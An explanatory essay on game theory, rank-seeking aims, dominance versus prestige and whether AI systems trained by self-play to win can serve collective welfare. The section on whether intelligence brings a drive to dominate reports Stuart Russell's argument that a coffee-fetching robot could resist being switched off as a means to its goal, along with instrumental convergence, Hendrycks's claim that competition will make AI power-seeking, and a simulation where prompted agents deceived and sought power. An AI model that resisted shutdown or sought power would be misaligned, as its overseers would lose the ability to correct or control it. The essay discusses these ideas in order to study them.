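# Can Systems Built to Win or Dominate Also Serve Collective Welfare?

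## Games, payoffs and collective welfare

Much of economic and political life is competitive, as when companies fight over market share or states over rank and influence. Whether an agent that aims to get ahead of others can also promote the good of everyone it affects is an old question. The question has taken a new form with artificial intelligence (AI), because developers now train some systems by having them defeat opponents. Most of the terms for discussing it come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

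Suppose engineers train a program only to beat rivals. It plays millions of contests against copies of itself, earning a point for each win and losing one for each defeat. A city then puts the program in charge of its traffic signals. The program has learned to plan ahead and anticipate what others will do, and both skills could shorten many journeys. But its training never rewarded it for shortening other people's journeys. Whether the program serves residents well depends on what counts as winning in the new job, and on whether one party's gain there has to be another's loss.

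### Games and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), a standard textbook, follows the usual practice of including everything a player wants in its payoff. A discussion of dominance has to separate payoffs from aims, because two players may collect the same points while one wants as many points as possible and the other wants more points than its opponent. In what follows, a payoff is what a player receives, and an aim is what it wants to achieve. The simplest aim is self-interest, which means making one's own payoff as large as possible.

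The most studied game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows their points, with the row player's first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The row player therefore gets more by defecting either way, and the same reasoning applies to the column player. So two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, though they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

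The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the dilemma requires only that four payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (say, 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the payoff of the lone cooperator (0). Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, devised the game in 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story of a prosecutor tempting each of two prisoners to confess, to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

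Flood and Dresher wanted to test a new concept, the Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches to cooperation alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily good for the players.

One modest standard for calling an outcome better is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation meets this standard, but moving from one-sided defection to mutual cooperation does not, because the defector's payoff falls from 5 to 3. If this is the only standard, there are no grounds for objecting to an outcome in which one player has everything and the other nothing, provided any change would make the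 winner worse off.

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case of a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (not cooperating), yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Overfishing has this structure, and so does a neighbourhood where every household would rather the others paid for the street lamps. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once.

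### Playing more than once

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and each can base its moves on what happened before. In theory, repetition does not help self-interested players if everyone knows which round is the last. Defecting is the better move in the last round whatever happened earlier. Since nothing done in the second-to-last round can change that, defecting is better there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Flood and Dresher's colleagues, with a hundred rounds to play, did not play this way. John Nash commented on their draft that people cannot be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves.

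Self-interested players can sustain cooperation when they do not know which round will be the last. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the present one, and suppose that the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns 5 in that round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The first total is at least as large as the second when δ is at least one half, so a purely self-interested player then has no reason to defect. A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. It won several tournaments between computer programs, and two players who both use it are also in equilibrium when δ is high enough.

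Mutual cooperation is only one of many results that repetition can sustain, though, and some of the others are lopsided. The folk theorem, so called because it was widely known before anyone wrote it down, describes the full range. Shoham and Leyton-Brown state it for games repeated forever in which players care about their average payoff. Any averages that the players could reach by mixing the outcomes of the single game can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, the payoff for defecting against a defector, so the players could average 3 each or 1 each. They could also alternate between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection, with the same player defecting every time, which gives that player an average of 4 and the other 1.5. The player getting 1.5 goes along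 because the alternative is 1.

### Two measures of collective welfare

Collective welfare measures how well everyone affected is doing. By default, it is the sum of their payoffs. The main alternative counts only the payoff of whoever is worst off.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation ranks highest on both measures of collective welfare, with a payoff sum of 6 and a payoff of 3 for the worst-off player. The measures disagree about which outcome ranks second. One-sided defection has a higher sum than mutual defection (5 against 2), but it leaves the worst-off player with less (0 against 1). Compared with mutual defection, then, a player who exploits a cooperative opponent raises collective welfare by the first measure and lowers it by the second. Whether dominance is good for the group can therefore depend on which measure is used, and the facts of the game don't determine that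 choice.

Summing payoffs also assumes that they come in comparable units. If a payoff only represents how a player ranks outcomes and gambles over them, multiplying all of that player's payoffs by 1,000 leaves the preferences unchanged but may change which outcome has the highest sum. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the problem to receiving payments in several currencies without knowing the exchange rates. Ten units of one currency and three of another are better than nine and three, and Pareto improvements rely on the same reasoning, but most comparisons are not so easy. The problem is smaller when payoffs are minutes or money and one is willing to treat one person's minute as equal to another's.

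Whether a contest appears to serve collective welfare can depend on whose payoffs are counted. Many contests affect people who do not compete in them, such as the customers of two competing firms or the voters in an election. Leaving out their payoffs can make a harmful contest look beneficial, or a beneficial one look harmful.

### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. (Any other constant total would be equivalent, since only differences between payoffs matter.) In rock, paper, scissors, for example, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and a tie gives both 0. In all other games, called general-sum, the total varies with what the players do. In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, the total is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does.

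Asking whether winning can serve collective welfare reveals little in a zero-sum game, because one player's gain is the other's loss and the total stays the same however they play. No outcome allows a Pareto improvement. Judging welfare by the worst-off player always favours a tie, because the loser's payoff is the negative of the winner's and falls as the margin of victory grows. Winning and collective welfare can agree or conflict in interesting ways only if the total can change or the contest affects outsiders. An election for a single seat, for example, is zero-sum between the two candidates, but the voters may do far better under one winner than under the other.

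Games of pure conflict are also rare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a classification of the simplest games, which have two players with two actions each. There are 144 such games if they are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, and in the vast majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player usually creates more common interest, since two of the three can then gain by combining against the other.

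AI research won its most famous victories in games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues list backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and the war video game StarCraft. These games attracted researchers partly for their mathematics. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result however well the opponent plays. Two such strategies together form a Nash equilibrium, and linear programming can find them efficiently. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that the games also appealed because contests with a clear winner and loser make for better drama. But a program that has played only such games has had no opportunity to learn to cooperate, and this worry led Dafoe and colleagues to call for a separate field of cooperative AI.

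Developers have since applied the method to general-purpose language models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models against themselves on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, rewarding only the result. One small model's average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a language model write 26 further zero-sum games and raised a similar average, over thirteen tests, from 45.5 to 64.9 per cent. Most of that gain came from a first stage of imitating a larger model's play, and competition against itself added the last 2.4 points. Li and colleagues had to define the training objective for each side separately, because the reward averaged over both sides is always zero. Such a reward cannot distinguish play that leaves the pair better off from play that leaves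 it worse off. The tests measured reasoning, so they do not show how a model trained in this way would treat the people who depend on it.

### What self-interest costs by itself

Collective welfare can suffer even when nobody wants to beat anyone else, as in a case the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers must travel from one town to another and can choose between two roads. The wide road always takes one minute. The narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it, so the trip is almost instant when the road is nearly empty and takes one minute when all 1,000 drivers use it.

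A self-interested driver picks the quicker road. As long as anyone else uses the wide road, the narrow one is at least as quick, so in equilibrium all 1,000 drivers take it. Each trip takes a minute, for a total delay of 1,000 minutes. If a dispatcher instead assigns x drivers to the narrow road and the rest to the wide one, the total delay is x²/1000 + (1000 − x) minutes, which is smallest at x = 500. The 500 drivers on the narrow road then take half a minute each and the 500 on the wide road take one minute each, for a total of 750 minutes.

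The loss arises because each driver considers only his own travel time. At the even split, a driver who moves from the wide road to the narrow one saves half a minute, but he adds a thousandth of a minute to the journey of each of the 500 people already there, for a total of half a minute. After that, each driver who switches saves less time and delays the others more. With 800 cars on the narrow road, the next driver to join saves about a fifth of a minute and adds four fifths of a minute to the others' combined travel time.

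The price of anarchy is the total cost in equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. (If a game has several equilibria, the convention is to use the worst.) *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) credits the term to the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou. For Pigou's roads, the ratio is 1000/750, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos assumed drivers who are "selfish (but not malicious)" and proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any road network where each road's delay grows linearly with its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the whole.

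That reassuring bound depends on delay rising in a straight line with traffic. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) replaces the narrow road's delay with a higher power of its traffic, so the road stays fast until it is almost full and then slows sharply. With the tenth power, all the drivers still take the narrow road and lose a total of 1,000 minutes. A dispatcher could cut that total to about 285 minutes by sending about 213 of them the long way round, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. As the power rises further, this ratio grows without limit.

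The choice of welfare measure matters here as well. In Pigou's original example, the slowest journey takes one minute with or without the dispatcher, so selfish driving does no harm if welfare is measured by the position of the worst off. In other networks, it can make everyone's journey longer. In an example due to Dietrich Braess, the same 1,000 drivers split evenly between two routes, each made up of one road that always takes a minute and one that takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it, and everyone arrives after a minute and a half. The authorities then open an instantaneous link between the midpoints of the two routes, which lets drivers take both variable roads and avoid both fixed ones. Every driver does so, and every journey now takes two minutes.

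## What it means to seek dominance

The drivers on Pigou's and Braess's roads delayed one another unintentionally. Each wanted a short journey and would not have minded if everyone else had arrived sooner. Seeking dominance involves something more, and the phrase covers at least four situations. An agent may want to outrank others, which is a rank aim. It may want control over what others can do as an end in itself. It may want such control only as a means to something else. Or it may hold a controlling position that it never sought, though people may still call it dominant.

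### Wanting to outrank others

Unlike self-interest, a rank aim depends on how a player's payoff compares with other people's. Suppose two players have 3 points each, and one of them can switch to an outcome that gives her 2 and her rival 0. She would refuse if she were self-interested, because she would lose a point, but accept if she had a rank aim, because she would lead by 2.

Spite is the wish to see somebody else lose, and it can conflict with the aim of ranking above them. A player who wants to rank higher would accept a switch from 3 points each to 10 for herself and 5 for her rival, because she would be 5 ahead, but a purely spiteful player would refuse because her rival would gain. Ambition need not involve rivals. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under three hours loses nothing if a thousand others do it too. Competence is an ability rather than an aim, so a surgeon may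 attract more patients than any colleague without ever comparing herself with them.

In game theory, a "dominant strategy" is one that does better for a player than any alternative, whatever the others do. The term is unrelated to seeking dominance over other players. Defecting is a dominant strategy in a single prisoner's dilemma, but two players who both defect get 1 point each, so neither dominates the other.

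### Wanting control, and merely having it

In 1938 the philosopher Bertrand Russell distinguished people who want power as a means of satisfying some other desire from people who want it as an end. Someone who wants power as an end, he wrote, "will choose his objective by the possibility of securing it" (quoted in Gomez-Martinez and Herz, *Who wants Power?*, 2025). His example was a politician who adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring him success, unlike one who enters public life to see certain measures enacted. The two may behave alike for years, and to tell them apart one would have to offer them power that would not advance any other goal.

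The economists Gomez-Martinez and Herz did roughly that with 1,800 people in six countries. Each participant made ten choices about how to divide points between two strangers, none of which affected the participant's own earnings. One option always gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 and the other an amount that varied from round to round, so the researchers could estimate the amount at which the participant would find the two options equally good. They then asked what the participant would pay to choose between two equally good options for a new pair of strangers, instead of letting someone else choose. Anyone who values control only for its results should pay nothing, since they would be equally happy with either option.

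Of the 1,514 people whose point of indifference the researchers could identify, 39.8 per cent behaved this way. Another 41.4 per cent paid to keep the choice, and 18.8 per cent paid to be rid of it. The choices were private, so nobody could pay to impress others. Those who paid to keep control gave up 8.2 per cent of their stake on average, so the taste for power was common but not very strong. They also tended to care less about equality between the strangers and to view authoritarian government more favourably. *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017) had already used a different game to show that a substantial fraction of people accept lower payoffs in exchange for power over others, a choice that self-interest can't explain.

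Wanting to run one's own affairs is different from wanting to control others. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit, but those decisions affected the subjects' own earnings as well as someone else's. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) separated the possible motives in experiments in France and Japan, and found that only self-reliance, not the desire for power, had a significant effect. So an agent that resists interference may have no wish to control anybody else.

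Political philosophers have paid most attention to power that someone simply holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the neorepublican view that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will. On this view, a slaveholder who leaves the people he enslaves alone still dominates them, because he could interfere at any time. A man in a patriarchal society may hold power over women even if he rejects it. The entry also describes warehouses where software assigns work and cuts the hours of anyone who misses its targets, and where workers typically cannot contest the result. Such software could have considerable control without wanting anything. Neorepublicans think only agents can dominate, so they would presumably blame the people who run the warehouse.

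### Five hard cases

A chess program's play cannot show whether it has a rank aim, even though the program looks like the clearest case of one. In a zero-sum game the opponent's payoff is the negative of one's own, so a player's lead is always twice its own payoff. A program that maximised its own points would therefore choose the same moves as one that maximised its lead. Strong chess players also seek control as a means, by restricting what their opponents can do, but that control ends with the game. The two aims would lead to different choices only in a job like running the city's traffic signals, where everyone can gain at once.

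A firm that wants the largest market share may want to be bigger than its rivals, or it may want the profits that size brings. Suppose it has 60 per cent of a market of 100,000 customers, and the market then doubles while a single rival takes 60 per cent of it. The firm now has 80,000 customers, up from 60,000. Assuming it earns the same from each customer, the firm should be pleased if it wants profit, but not if it wants to be the biggest.

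An air traffic controller decides where and when every pilot in her sector may fly, but few people would call her domineering. She uses control to keep aircraft apart, works within strict rules and hands over to a colleague at the end of her shift. But if she opposed a new system that could keep the aircraft apart more safely without her, only because she would miss giving instructions, she would want control for its own sake.

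A guardian may never have sought control, as when a child's parents die and a court appoints an aunt. If the aunt uses her control for the child's good, she will prepare the child to manage without her, but if she has come to enjoy having control, she will keep finding reasons to delay this. She has power over the child until then, whatever her motive, so the child's safety also depends on whether a court can overrule her.

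A peacekeeping force is harder to classify because it must be stronger than the armed groups it separates, so it has to care about its relative strength. But it wants that superiority to prevent fighting. If both groups disarmed, the force could shrink or leave with its purpose achieved. If it kept building up its strength after that, it would have acquired some other aim.

### Dominance and prestige

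Psychologists often use "dominance" more narrowly, for one way of gaining rank. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force, from prestige, which is deference that others give freely. It explains prestige by the human habit of learning from one another. People who copied the most successful members of their group did better than people who copied at random. To copy them well, people needed to spend time near them, so they offered deference in exchange for access. Newcomers could then see who received the most deference and start by copying them.

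Dominance and prestige can both bring influence. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) had groups of strangers complete a task together and then rate one another. People who intimidated the others (dominance) and people who shared their expertise (prestige) both gained influence, as measured by the ratings and by how far they changed the group's behaviour, but only those who shared expertise were well liked. Cheng and colleagues treat dominance and prestige as strategies rather than types of person, so the same person can use both. A teacher may rule some pupils by fear of punishment and have the sincere respect of others.

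In their review *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich argue that coercion does much to determine status among humans, though they acknowledge that some researchers doubt this. Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that coercion brings some rewards but also considerable disadvantages. For *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) asked 496 people in four rural Colombian communities whom they considered prestigious or dominant. They then had the same people play games in which they could give money to neighbours they knew, take it from them, or pay to punish them by reducing what they had. Prestigious people received more gifts, and their neighbours took from them and punished them less. Dominant people also received more gifts and had more friends, but their neighbours feared and distrusted them, and were more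 likely to take from them and punish them.

People also want power for different reasons. *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes among the desires to coerce others, to be admired, and to take responsibility for a group. The desire to coerce was associated with anger and retaliation. The desire to take responsibility was associated with helping, and it was the only one of the three that independently predicted who reached higher ranks at work. All three were strongly related to a common desire for power, though, so having one is weak evidence that a person lacks the others.

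An agent that wants to come first has to choose between dominance and prestige. If it relies on prestige, it must offer something that others value, so its wish for rank gives it a reason to be useful. This is probably the most encouraging part of the distinction for anyone who hopes that competitive agents can do good. But the incentive depends on followers being able to judge what they are getting and to stop deferring when it disappoints them.

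*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) shows how that can go wrong without coercion. In its experiments, 800 people in groups of ten judged whether a display contained more blue or more yellow dots. Over 40 rounds, each participant chose a group member to copy, after seeing how accurate the members had been and how often others had copied them. Influence became very unequal, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.47, where 0 means everyone has the same influence and a value near 1 means one person has almost all of it. When participants saw only whether each member's last answer had been right, they gave popularity more than three times as much weight as accuracy, although popularity was then a weak guide to skill at best. In a computer model that used the measured sensitivity to prestige and put no limit on a popular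 individual's reach, the whole population ended up deferring to one individual.

Prestige can also turn into coercive power, so an agent that earns first place by being useful may later keep it by punishing or controlling others. Zeng and colleagues describe how an admired leader gathers a coalition and can then use it to punish disloyal followers or outsiders. In larger societies, prestige may bring wealth or office, and with them control over other people's livelihoods.

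### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Fears that advanced AI will seek control often seem to assume that a very intelligent system would want it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected that assumption in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American. Their argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It provides the means and not the goal.
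2. Animals owe their basic goals of surviving and reproducing to natural selection, which built them in as instincts.
3. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence was key to social dominance and helped individuals to reproduce. People therefore confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.
4. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

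LeCun and Zador conclude that an AI system would have no wish of its own to take over the world. They argue that intelligence does not entail a drive for dominance, and cite other intelligent animals as examples. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador infer that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, though they cite no evidence for this.

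The elephants do suggest that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate, since the two sexes presumably differ little in intelligence. But the males fight, according to the article, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Dominance is useful when something scarce goes to whoever ranks highest, and this is true of other animals besides primates. Zeng and colleagues note that biologists first described a pecking order among chickens. In the standard models, animals that repeatedly compete for food or mates do better by settling who yields to whom than by fighting every time.

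The main reply to LeCun and Zador is that an agent may seek control as a means, without any drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave them the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off before it finishes, the robot has a reason to prevent this if it can, because the coffee is then more likely to arrive. It doesn't need an instinct for survival or power to have that reason. LeCun answered that designers would have to be remarkably stupid to build such a machine without safeguards, and that goals adopted as means are much weaker than built-in ones. His answer shifts the dispute from what goals intelligent systems have to how reliably people can design them. The four premises don't cover design reliability, and they don't rule out instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the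 same means, such as power.

A second reply is that people do set the goals of AI systems, but winning may be one of those goals. Liu et al. and Li et al., for example, rewarded language models for beating opponents. Training is not natural selection, but it also preserves whatever behaviour succeeds, so a model that learns from contests could come to seek rank. It could equally become good at the games without seeking rank anywhere else, and only experiments on trained systems can show which happens.

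Language models can act on a desire for power if someone gives them one. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 model-driven agents who had to work in shared factories to survive. When the researchers prompted all the agents to value power, the population stayed low. Individual agents in the study's simulations also showed deception and power-seeking. Because the values came from prompts, the result does not show that training would instil them.

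Competition between developers might have a similar effect without anyone intending it. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that rivalry among corporations and militaries already amounts to natural selection on AI systems and will make them selfish and hungry for dominance. This would undercut the premise that AI has not gone through natural selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that this possibility has received surprisingly little attention. The effect depends largely on what the competition rewards. If customers prefer systems that follow instructions, it could favour obedience, much as farmers have bred docile cattle.

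### Three senses of "compatible"

Even when it is clear what kind of dominance an agent seeks, the claim that its aim is compatible with collective welfare can mean three things. The aims are compatible in outcome if the same action serves both in a given situation. They are compatible as a limit if the agent pursues one within limits set by the other. For example, it might cooperate on condition that it never finishes behind, or try to win without leaving outsiders worse off. The aims are compatible after winning if they remain compatible once the agent is strong enough to change the rules.

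Suppose two companies run ferries to an island with 100 inhabitants. Carrying a passenger costs a company 5. Sixty islanders would pay up to 20 for a crossing and the other forty up to 8. Both companies charge 12, so only sixty people travel, thirty with each company. The islanders gain 480 (60 × 8) and each company earns 210, for a total of 900.

One company then sets out to earn more than the other and cuts its fare to 6. Its rival has debts to pay and cannot match the price. All 100 islanders now travel with the cheaper company, whose profit falls from 210 to 100. A company that cared only about that day's profit would not have cut its fare, but this one was level with its rival and is now 100 ahead. The islanders' gain rises to 920 and the total to 1,020. The same fare cut serves both dominance and collective welfare, so the two are compatible in outcome.

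The rival closes, and the winner buys the island's only pier and refuses to let anyone else use it. With nobody left to beat, its aim of outranking rivals no longer gives it a reason to keep fares low, so it raises the fare to 18. Forty islanders stop travelling, the company earns 780, and the remaining passengers gain only 120 between them. The total is back to 900 and the islanders are much worse off than before the contest began, so the two aims were not compatible after the company won.

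Before the winner bought the pier, the islanders could have switched to another company if the winner treated them badly. Zeng and colleagues call this bargaining power leverage. In many species, a dominant animal can take less from subordinates who can leave or withhold help it cannot compel. A kind owner might have kept the fare at 6 after buying the pier, and the agreement would have survived the victory. Neorepublicans would still object, because the low fare would last only as long as the owner chose.

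## Agents that want more than their rivals

The ferry company gave up 110 of profit to get ahead of its rival. Whether that was a good bargain depends on how much the company cared about being ahead. A simple way to express this is to subtract part of the rival's payoff from the agent's own:

objective = own payoff − β × rival's payoff

The rank weight β is 0 for a self-interested agent and 1 for an agent that wants only the largest possible lead. Before the fare cut, both companies earned 210, so the first company's objective was 210 − 210β. After the cut, it earned 100 and its rival earned nothing, so its objective was 100. The cut therefore raised its objective if β was above about 0.52.

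Two agents with β = 1 are in a zero-sum game, whatever game they started with. Each tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, so their objectives add up to zero in every outcome. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) adds that every symmetric zero-sum game can arise in this way from some other symmetric game (one in which both players have the same options and payoffs).

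No deal can please both of these agents. If they could move from 3 points each to 10 for one and 5 for the other, the agent getting 5 would refuse because it would fall 5 points behind. An outcome worth 10 points to each would not tempt either agent, because neither would lead.

Agents with a lower β can still make deals. If both have the same β, their objectives add up to (1 − β) times their total payoff, so a deal that raises the total can satisfy both if they split the gain evenly enough. An agent with β = 0.5, for example, accepts any deal in which it gains more than half as much as its rival does.

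### Mixing winning with welfare

A designer who wants a program to win and also to do good might reward it partly for its lead and partly for the total payoff. Let λ be the weight on the lead and 1 − λ the weight on the total:

λ(own − rival's) + (1 − λ)(own + rival's) = own + (1 − 2λ) × rival's

At λ = ½ the rival's payoff cancels out, so an agent that gives equal weight to winning and welfare maximizes only its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector leads by 5 and the total is 5, for an average of 5. Mutual cooperation gives a lead of 0 and a total of 6, for an average of 3. Mutual defection averages 1 and lone cooperation 0. These averages are the game's original payoffs, so a program designed with this mix still defects.

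The designer has to put more than five sixths of the weight on the total to make cooperation the better choice in a single round whatever the other player does. If the designer rewards the average payoff instead of the total, an even mix has a β of one third, which is worse than self-interest. If the total includes outsiders, an even mix gives each outsider's payoff half as much weight as the program's own and still gives the rival's none.

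*Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) describes Kalai and Kalai's result that every two-player game splits in exactly one way into a team game, where both players get the same payoff, and a zero-sum game. A player's payoff is the sum of the two parts, so self-interest lies halfway between serving collective welfare and beating a rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects instead of cooperating always gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part and loses 0.5 or 1.5 in the team part, depending on what the other player does. A rank weight β multiplies the team part by 1 − β and the zero-sum part by 1 + β, so it makes the gain from defecting larger and the loss smaller.

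### How rank aims undermine repeated cooperation

Rank aims also make cooperation harder to sustain in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose again that both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever, and that δ is the probability of another round. (Economists also use δ as a discount factor, the value of a point next round relative to a point now, and the algebra is the same.)

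To a player with rank weight β, a round of mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 3β and a round of mutual defection 1 − β. Exploiting a cooperator is worth the full 5, because the cooperator gets nothing. Steady cooperation is therefore worth (3 − 3β)/(1 − δ) in total, and defecting at once is worth 5 + δ(1 − β)/(1 − δ). Cooperation is stable only if the first is at least as large as the second, which means

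δ ≥ (2 + 3β)/(4 + β)

The threshold is 0.5 at β = 0, about 0.78 at β = 0.5, and 1 at β = 1. The game's expected length must therefore be at least 2 rounds for self-interested players, 4.5 for players with β = 0.5, and 24.5 for players with β = 0.9. At β = 1, no game that might end is long enough. Mutual cooperation keeps the players level, while a single defection gives the defector a lead of 5, which the victim cannot win back if the defector keeps defecting.

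A different punishment would not help, since permanent defection is the harshest one available in this game. Each player's threshold depends on that player's own β, so a single strongly competitive player can make cooperation unstable even if another player is not competitive.

Concern for fairness has the opposite effect. In *Patience or Fairness?*, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012) found that it sustains cooperation at lower discount factors, so it partly replaces patience. Among firms, Matsumura and Matsushima found in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior* that caring about relative performance destabilises collusion, which may benefit customers.

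### Strategies that no opponent can outdo

An agent may care more about never being behind than about having a large lead. In *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, Chalub and Souza (2025) call a strategy insuperable if it guarantees that the opponent never gets more than the player who uses it. They prove that at least one player in any two-player game has such a strategy.

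Their proof uses a result about linear inequalities, but the theory of zero-sum games gives a shorter one. If both players care only about the lead, the largest lead one player can guarantee is the negative of the largest lead the other can guarantee. These two leads cannot both be below zero, so at least one player can be sure of not finishing behind. In a symmetric game both are zero, so both players have an insuperable strategy. Such a strategy may require choosing at random, in which case the guarantee holds for average payoffs.

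An insuperable strategy can be a terrible way to earn points. Call the two options in one of Chalub and Souza's examples investing and holding back:

| | Hold back | Invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **Invest** | 4, 5 | 8, 8 |

Investing earns a player 4 instead of 2 if the other player holds back, and 8 instead of 5 if the other player invests, so a player who maximises payoff would always invest. But a player who invests while the other holds back finishes behind, 4 to 5. Holding back leads to either a tie at 2 or a one-point lead, so it is the only insuperable strategy, meaning one that never finishes behind. If both players hold back, they earn 4 points in total, compared with 16 if both invest.

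Here self-interested players would both reach the best outcome, and only the rank aim prevents it. This makes a stronger case against rank aims than a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where self-interested players defect anyway and a rank aim does no further damage.

The public goods game can have the same feature. Each member of a group may put one unit into a pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. With four members and r = 6, a contributor gets back 1.5 for each unit, so even a selfish member gains by contributing. If everyone contributes, each member gains 5. If one member holds out, that member gains 4.5 and the other three gain 3.5 each. The holdout gives up half a unit but finishes one unit ahead of the others, a lead that is the same for any r, and if all four hold out to get ahead, none of them gains anything.

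In the hawk-dove game, two animals meet over a resource worth V. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight, which reduces their combined payoff by C. With V = 4 and C = 6, two doves get 2 each, a hawk meeting a dove gets 4 while the dove gets 0, and two hawks get −1 each. Self-interested players act as hawks two thirds of the time. Always playing hawk is insuperable, because a hawk either ties with another hawk or beats a dove. This holds however large C is, so two players who refuse to be outdone would fight even over a resource worth very little.

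### Why small populations favour rank

Evolution may explain why animals would accept such losses. In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether an animal would ever harm itself in order to harm another more. Biologists now call such behaviour Hamiltonian spite, whether or not the animal wishes anybody ill. Natural selection could favour spite because selection depends on leaving more offspring than others do.

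The investing game shows why population size matters. Suppose a population consists of two animals, one that invests and one that holds back, and that they reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. The one that holds back gets 5 and the investor gets 4, so by Chalub and Souza's calculation the type that holds back has a 5/9 chance of taking over. If a second investor joins and every animal plays both of the others, the one that holds back still gets 5 in each game. Each investor gets 4 against it but averages 6, because the spiteful animal can't reduce the 8 that each investor gets from playing the other.

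Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, worked out the general case and found that spite becomes stronger as the population shrinks. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, restates Schaffer's condition for a population of N that competes in groups of n. Under this condition, selection favours animals that behave as if they were subtracting a share β of their opponents' average payoff from their own, where β = (n − 1)/(N − 1). In contests between two animals, β is 1 in a population of two, 0.5 in a population of three and 0.01 in a population of 101.

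The formula also shows that large numbers don't help if the whole population takes part in one contest, because n then equals N and the weight is 1 at any size. This is the case when a thousand people share one pot, since anyone who contributes nothing is still ahead of everyone who contributed. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) makes the related point that earlier biological models in which spite evolved had often implicitly assumed that animals competed locally.

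Spite can even spread through an unlimited population if individuals replace one another based on single encounters. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models animals that meet in random pairs, where the one that does worse may switch to the other's type. If only the encounter counts, hawks displace doves completely, because a hawk always does better than the dove it meets. Hawks keep spreading even when they are so common that they earn less than doves on average. If success in the wider population also counts, the result is the same as for players with a β between 0 and 1.

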